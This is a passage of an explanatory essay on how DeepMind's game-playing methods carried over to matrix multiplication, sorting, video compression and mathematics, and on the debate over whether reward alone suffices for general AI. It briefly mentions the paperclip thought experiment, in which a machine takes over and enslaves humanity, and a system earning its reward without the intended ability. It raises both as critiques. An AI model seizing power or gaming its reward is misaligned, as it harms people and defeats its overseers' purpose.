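AlphaTensor's best-known result is for multiplying four-by-four matrices. Using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and nobody had improved on that in 50 years. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. When the method is repeated on larger and larger blocks, the number of multiplications grows as the matrix size to the power 2.778, down from 2.807. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns need about 19%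 fewer multiplications. Theorists already had methods with an exponent near 2.373, but those are of no practical use.

With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not beat 49 multiplications for four-by-four matrices. It did reduce the number for some other sizes, such as from 80 to 76 for a four-by-five matrix times a five-by-five one. When the team rewarded it for short running times on a particular chip, it also found methods that ran faster on that chip than Strassen's.

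AlphaTensor lowered the record for multiplying five-by-five matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) reduced it to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$ is still not the end of the story*, by transforming AlphaTensor's solution step by step until they could drop one multiplication. They also started from the ordinary four-by-four method, which uses 64 multiplications, and found a method with 47 that differed from AlphaTensor's. Unlike AlphaTensor's designers, they already knew that 47 was possible. Still, their search reached that number without a neural network, so AlphaZero's algorithm was one good way to attack the problem but not the only one.

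In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first method outside arithmetic modulo 2 to need fewer than 49. Mathematicians soon adapted the method to work without complex numbers. The same year, Moosbauer and Michael Poole reduced the number of multiplications for five-by-five matrices to 93 in any arithmetic, again without a neural network.

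Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, presents AlphaEvolve as a successor to AlphaGo, searching for better code as AlphaGo searched for the best move. The two methods do resemble each other, but only loosely. AlphaEvolve uses language models, first trained to predict human text, to write changes to a program. It then runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. It did not learn from self-play and does not use AlphaZero's tree search.

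### AlphaDev and sorting

AlphaDev also used AlphaZero's algorithm, but to write very short programs. Sorting software usually splits a long list into small pieces and sorts those with a special routine, so computers run the routines for three, four or five items trillions of times a day. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) had AlphaDev build such routines from machine instructions, the basic steps a processor carries out. Each move in the game adds one instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. The system then runs the unfinished routine on test lists and rewards correct order and speed or shortness.

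| Items to sort | Best human routine | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 |

The team called one shortcut the swap move. At one point, the human-written routine for sorting three items, A, B and C, finds the smallest of them. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so finding the smaller of A and B is enough. Justine (2023), a programmer who maintains a C library, showed that this removes a single copying instruction from the finished code.

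The team translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a widely used C++ standard library, which adopted them. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) of DeepMind wrote that the system showed how AlphaZero's approach could transfer "from games to scientific challenges", and they compared the swap move to move 37, AlphaGo's most famous surprise against Lee. They also reported a 30% gain on part of a hashing function, which software uses to look up stored data.

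The 70% figure makes the discovery look bigger than it was. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the swap move and partly to branchless code, which avoids "if" steps where a processor may lose time by guessing wrongly what comes next. People had been writing branchless sorting routines for years, including the human routines in the table. For five items, the library received a version with 43 instructions, compared with 46 in the human one. Removing three instructions can't explain most of a 70% gain, so most of it probably came from replacing older library code with a known technique.

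Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, challenged AlphaDev's results for sorting three items. The AlphaDev team had written that an exhaustive search proved that no routine shorter than 17 instructions exists. Neri, an independent researcher, produced one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which does not. He also wrote a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions but runs faster than AlphaDev's, which took 6% to 29% longer in his tests, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri did not claim that the faster routine was original, and thought someone had very likely written it before.

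His point about speed is stronger, since speed was the purpose. The shorter routines refute the claim as the team worded it, but the 15-instruction version uses a lookup table and kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could not choose. AlphaDev's results are strong among routines limited to the instructions it could use. Ullrich and Hack (2024) proved in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, not counting those that read the numbers from memory and write them back. The four reads and four writes bring the minimum to 28, which both AlphaDev and people had reached.

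Ullrich and Hack question whether AlphaDev needed reinforcement learning to find its sorting routines. They wrote a classical search program with no neural network and gave it shortcuts designed for sorting. On an ordinary notebook computer, its search was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's on a cluster of Google's specialised chips, and some of the routines it found ran faster than the best existing ones. But they also tried a wide range of older methods, and none could find routines for sorting more than three items, which AlphaDev had been the first to do.

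The AlphaDev team had made a similar comparison. They built a competing search method that changed a program at random and usually kept the changes that helped. It failed to find the best routines when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human routine, it matched AlphaDev on sorting three, four and five items and used less computation. AlphaDev stayed ahead on routines that must accept lists of different lengths. These routines need "if" steps, so a shorter program is not always faster. The learned value estimate seems to have been most useful where people had no good starting point and no simple substitute for measuring speed.

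Other programmers have since used the routines in larger sorting programs. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) built them into Quick Sort, a standard method for sorting long lists, and made it 1.5 times as fast on lists that were already in order.

### Why these problems suited the method

Video compression was MuZero's first use outside research. A program that compresses video must decide how much detail to keep in each frame while staying within a limit on total size, so bits used on one frame are not available for later ones. DeepMind trained MuZero to make these decisions one after another. The training kept a form of self-play, in which the program won if it did better on a video than in its own recent attempts. In February 2022 DeepMind reported that the system reduced the bits needed by about 4% on average across a large and varied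 set of videos. This was close to the 5% Silver had forecast in 2020. DeepMind also said that YouTube had begun using the system on some of its traffic.

A 4% saving for YouTube and a slightly faster sorting routine that runs trillions of times a day are both worth a lot, but neither is the kind of scientific discovery Hassabis had in mind when he spoke of new drugs and materials. The method carried over most fully to problems that people could turn into something much like a game. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis names three things DeepMind looks for in a problem: a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

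Matrix multiplication, sorting and video compression all have a score that a computer can check and a simulator that takes very little compute to run. A computer can check a matrix method by subtraction, test whether a sorted list is in order, and measure the size and quality of a compressed video. AlphaEvolve also depends on automatic scoring. Protein folding had a clear objective but no simulator that was both fast and accurate, and DeepMind got around this only because laboratories had spent decades determining protein structures. Finding the room-temperature superconductor that Hassabis called the holy grail in 2017 is also a clear objective, but the decisive test of a candidate is to make the material and measure it.

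## Whether search and learning from experience are enough for general AI

In Oxford in 2016, Hassabis thought that reinforcement learning could be enough for AGI. But in his March 2026 essay, he wrote that a combination of three things would "prove to be critical for AGI": the understanding of the world that Google's Gemini models learn from text, images, audio and video; the search and planning used in AlphaGo; and the use of specialised tools. For instance, a general system could call on AlphaFold when it needed a protein's structure. Silver has moved the other way, and has argued since 2021 that learning from experience can be enough.

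Hassabis has also become more modest about what AlphaGo achieved. He called move 37 a glimpse of original thinking, but wrote that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo could learn to play well because every game ended in a win or a loss, but nobody has a comparable score for how good a newly invented game is.

In October 2026, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, down from his estimate of three to five earlier in the year. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, also describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Because the test supplies that knowledge, Hassabis evidently expects AGI to start from human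 knowledge.

### The argument that reward is enough

Silver made the stronger claim in *Reward is enough* (2021), which he wrote with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and taught Silver. The paper's argument has four steps.

1. An intelligent agent has one goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a single number, though it can combine several aims.

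2. In a rich environment, even a simple reward calls for many abilities. Silver and his co-authors imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well it would have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

3. The abilities therefore don't need separate goals. Researchers have usually given each ability a task of its own, such as recognising objects for perception, as the lecture slides in McGill University's *Reward is Enough* explain. On the new view, perception, language, social intelligence and the rest all develop because they help to earn the reward.

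4. A good enough trial-and-error learner in a rich enough environment would acquire all these abilities, and so could become an AGI.

The pebble example makes the second step plausible, but the argument depends on the fourth step, which has much less support. An agent may need a skill to earn more reward and still never discover it by trial and error, which is why AlphaStar started from human games. Silver and his co-authors did not guarantee how much experience their agent would need, so it could need too much to be a practical route to AGI.

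Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), and complained that its defenders kept asserting it without specific evidence. His criticism is fair if the claim is meant to explain intelligence in general, because one can describe almost any behaviour after the fact as maximising some reward. The claim is clearer as a prediction about engineering, because somebody could build such an agent and test what it can do.

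Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, attacked the first step. They accepted that intelligence involves maximising reward, but not that one number can stand for all of an agent's aims. The usual way to get one number is to add the aims together with fixed weights, and this rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot can behave in three ways:

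| Behaviour | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 0 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the totals are

$$\text{Rush} = 10w, \qquad \text{Creep} = 10(1-w), \qquad \text{Compromise} = 4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

Whatever w is, either Rush or Creep scores at least 5. The robot will never choose the compromise, even if its owner would much prefer it.

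A single reward can still favor the compromise if it is the lower of the two scores, since the compromise then earns 4 and the others earn nothing. The fault therefore lies in adding the scores with fixed weights, not in using a single number. But Vamplew and colleagues also objected that some priorities can't be reduced to one number, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. They argued too that an agent that receives a separate score for each aim can learn about all of them at once and then adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, which an agent that has only received the total has no basis for doing.

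They also questioned the evidence from biology, including the dopamine neurons that Hassabis had cited in Oxford. They pointed out that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and isn't a single measure of how well the animal is doing. Evolution may select for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals with many separate drives, and the value an animal's brain puts on food rises and falls with its hunger.

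Finally, Vamplew and colleagues were concerned that a paper calling for the development of AGI did not discuss safety. The pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity to make more of them. But they agreed that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and at least simple language, so their case that AGI shouldn't be built this way is stronger than their case that it can't be.

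### From human data to experience

By 2025 language models had become far more general than any game-playing program, and Silver had to explain why. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divided recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with precise rewards, but they admitted that these agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. In the "era of human data", language models could do many tasks because human writing contains examples of them, and researchers largely dropped learning from experience "in favour of more general-purpose agents". This was a notable concession to critics of the game programs, since Silver had led the AlphaGo team.

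Silver and Sutton argued that relying on human data now limits AI. They said the best of that data will soon run out, and that a system that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. Their example was an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might explain the physical world through spirits. To get beyond that, people had to run experiments and see what happened.

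They expected the next generation of agents to differ from language models in four ways:

- An agent would learn continuously for months or years, where a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh.
- It would act through sensors, software and laboratory equipment as well as through text.
- Its rewards would come from measured results. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a better reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake.
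- It would plan by predicting the effects of its actions, and might come to reason in ways unlike human language.

The paper also contains an answer to Vamplew and colleagues, although it does not name them. A neural network could combine many measurements into one reward based on what the user wants. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and it would adjust the mixture when the user was dissatisfied. The network would not have to add its inputs with fixed weights, so the household robot could learn to compromise. Silver and Sutton thought people could also use the network to correct a paperclip maker before it did much harm, though they wrote that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

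Human data still had a place in this scheme, since the paper's main example of learning from experience, a mathematics program called AlphaProof, began with human proofs. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without human examples. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes a "superlearner" that will discover everything for itself, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn from the results of its actions in "a world built to teach it", and might rediscover language, mathematics and the laws of physics before going beyond them.

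Huang and Lin support the plan by citing AlphaGo's ratings, which they say rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000 when Silver removed human games from its training. But most of that gain came with AlphaGo Master, which still trained on human games.

Investors are funding a serious trial of the plan. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, has also invested and is offering the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). Three of the six people who joined as cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, and will lead that research at the company.

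The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* pointed out in April, when the company had no product, that reinforcement learning has done best where winning is clear, and that nobody knows how to define winning for general intelligence. A system may also find a way to earn its reward without gaining the ability the reward was meant to measure.

A "world built to teach it" raises another problem, which Sutton, Silver's co-author, has put most forcefully. Sutton founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to keep changing. They call synthetic data, or computer-generated training data, "a big mistake".

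Sutton agrees with Silver that agents should learn from experience, and estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. But if Sutton is right about simulators, a superlearner could master its artificial world and still be unprepared for ours. Silver could reply that the agent would only begin learning in the artificial world and would continue outside it. It would then face the limit that he and Sutton described in 2025, which is that real experiments take time and a drug trial can't finish overnight. Self-play avoided that limit because each game of Go took little time or computing power.

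Language is an especially awkward case. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that agents can invent their own signals when they benefit from communicating. There is no reason for those signals to resemble English, so a superlearner that people could talk to would have to learn from people at some stage.

### How the most general systems learn

When AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, rejected the idea that reinforcement learning was nearly enough for general AI. He wrote on Facebook that most human and animal learning is unsupervised, meaning it comes from observing the world without being given rewards or right answers. He compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He said researchers knew how to do supervised and reinforcement learning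 but not unsupervised learning.

*Reward is enough* answers this sort of objection by arguing that learning from a fixed collection of data may only solve problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a huge record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

Language models partly support both sides. The first stage of their training, predicting human text, is close to what LeCun meant by the cake. But the second stage, reinforcement learning, can improve them much more than his comparison to a cherry suggests.

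DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows those gains clearly because its developers skipped the usual step between the two stages, in which a model studies worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a language model already trained on trillions of words and word fragments. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try another approach when one failed, although nobody had shown it how.

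Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that the era of experience has begun. But the model's starting score of 15.6% also matters, because a program rewarded only for right answers learns nothing until it produces some. A network that started from random numbers would write gibberish. Training on human text enabled the model to earn its first rewards, much as human games did for AlphaStar.

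AlphaProof is closer to the Go programs. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The statement still to be proved is like a position on the board, each step of the proof is a move, and the game ends when nothing remains to prove. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, including Hassabis and Silver, call the system "AlphaZero-inspired" in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model proposes steps, a search explores them, and each proof that Lean accepts trains the model to find harder ones.

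Few people write mathematics in Lean, so the team trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into it from ordinary language. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The conditions were easier than the students' because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days,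 while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

AlphaProof is the best evidence that AlphaZero's method can add something to a language model. The method has always needed a perfect, automatic way to check results, and AlphaProof had one in the proof checker Lean. Lean can check proofs in any branch of mathematics, a much wider domain than Go, but it can't evaluate a medical diagnosis or a business plan.

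A year later, a version of Gemini using a mode called Deep Think scored 35 points, reaching gold-medal level. It worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Hassabis wrote that it used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", but Google has disclosed little about what that means. Google's July 2025 announcement described "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering, and new reinforcement learning techniques for multi-step reasoning. It did not mention a tree search or a separate value network. Exploring several solutions is search in a loose sense, so Deep Think may have been inspired by AlphaGo without using its algorithm.

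Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek reported in the first version of their paper that they had tried an AlphaZero-style tree search. They had trouble with it because text offers far more possible continuations than chess does, and they struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers. AlphaProof shows that the difficulty is not universal. Still, the case that AGI needs reinforcement learning is now stronger than the case that it needs tree search, because language models have learned to try out and abandon ideas within their written reasoning.

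DeepMind's work on games has also changed direction. In 2016 DeepMind hoped that mastering games would lead to general AI, but SIMA 2, the game-playing agent it announced in November 2025, is built on Gemini, a fairly general AI trained largely on human data. SIMA 2 learned first from recordings of people playing, and it can then improve through its own play, with Gemini generating tasks and estimating how well it did them. It follows instructions in three-dimensional video games, including some it did not train on, which makes it a general agent in a way that AlphaZero was not, though only within virtual worlds.

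General AI may not need human data. Go programs also relied on human games until AlphaGo Zero. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and the superlearner would have to master the whole range of human tasks without either. Nobody has yet built a general agent without human data. Systems trained on human data can also make discoveries, at least when they can test their ideas. AlphaEvolve uses language models trained on human text, and it found a new way to multiply matrices. That is evidence against Silver's claim that such systems "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", and it fits Hassabis's mixed approach better than Silver's reliance on experience alone.

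### Whether games made DeepMind late to language models

If general systems had to begin with human text, DeepMind may have used its early lead to work on the wrong problem. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. DeepMind described its own larger model, Gopher, in December 2021. It also built a chatbot, Sparrow, which it described in September 2022 but did not release to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later.

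In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that the success of transformers, the network design behind modern language models, was "probably the only surprise" to him in 15 years on the scientific side. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, "without having to act in the world", whether through robots or simulations. He suggested that this worked because language may carry more information about the world than linguists thought, and because the people who rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning may pass on some of their own experience of the world.

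This amounts to admitting that a central assumption behind the work on games was wrong. The assumption was that a machine had to act in order to understand, but learning from text turned out to be a faster way to gain understanding. Games had seemed a sensible place to begin because a machine could act in them safely millions of times.

Hassabis defended starting with games, which he considered the right place to test reinforcement learning when researchers had used it mostly on toy problems. He also said he would have preferred a slower course, with scientists developing AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, perhaps ten years later. In the meantime, they would have built specialised systems such as AlphaFold. That plan ended when chatbots made general AI a commercial race.

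The focus on games seems to explain only part of the delay. DeepMind had a larger language model than GPT-3 almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, so by then it was further behind in products than in research. But the surprise Hassabis described helps explain why OpenAI reached large language models first. Doubts about the company have since returned for another reason. Kahn wrote in September 2026 that a run of departures to rival companies, including those of people Silver recruited, had added to a perception that DeepMind was struggling.
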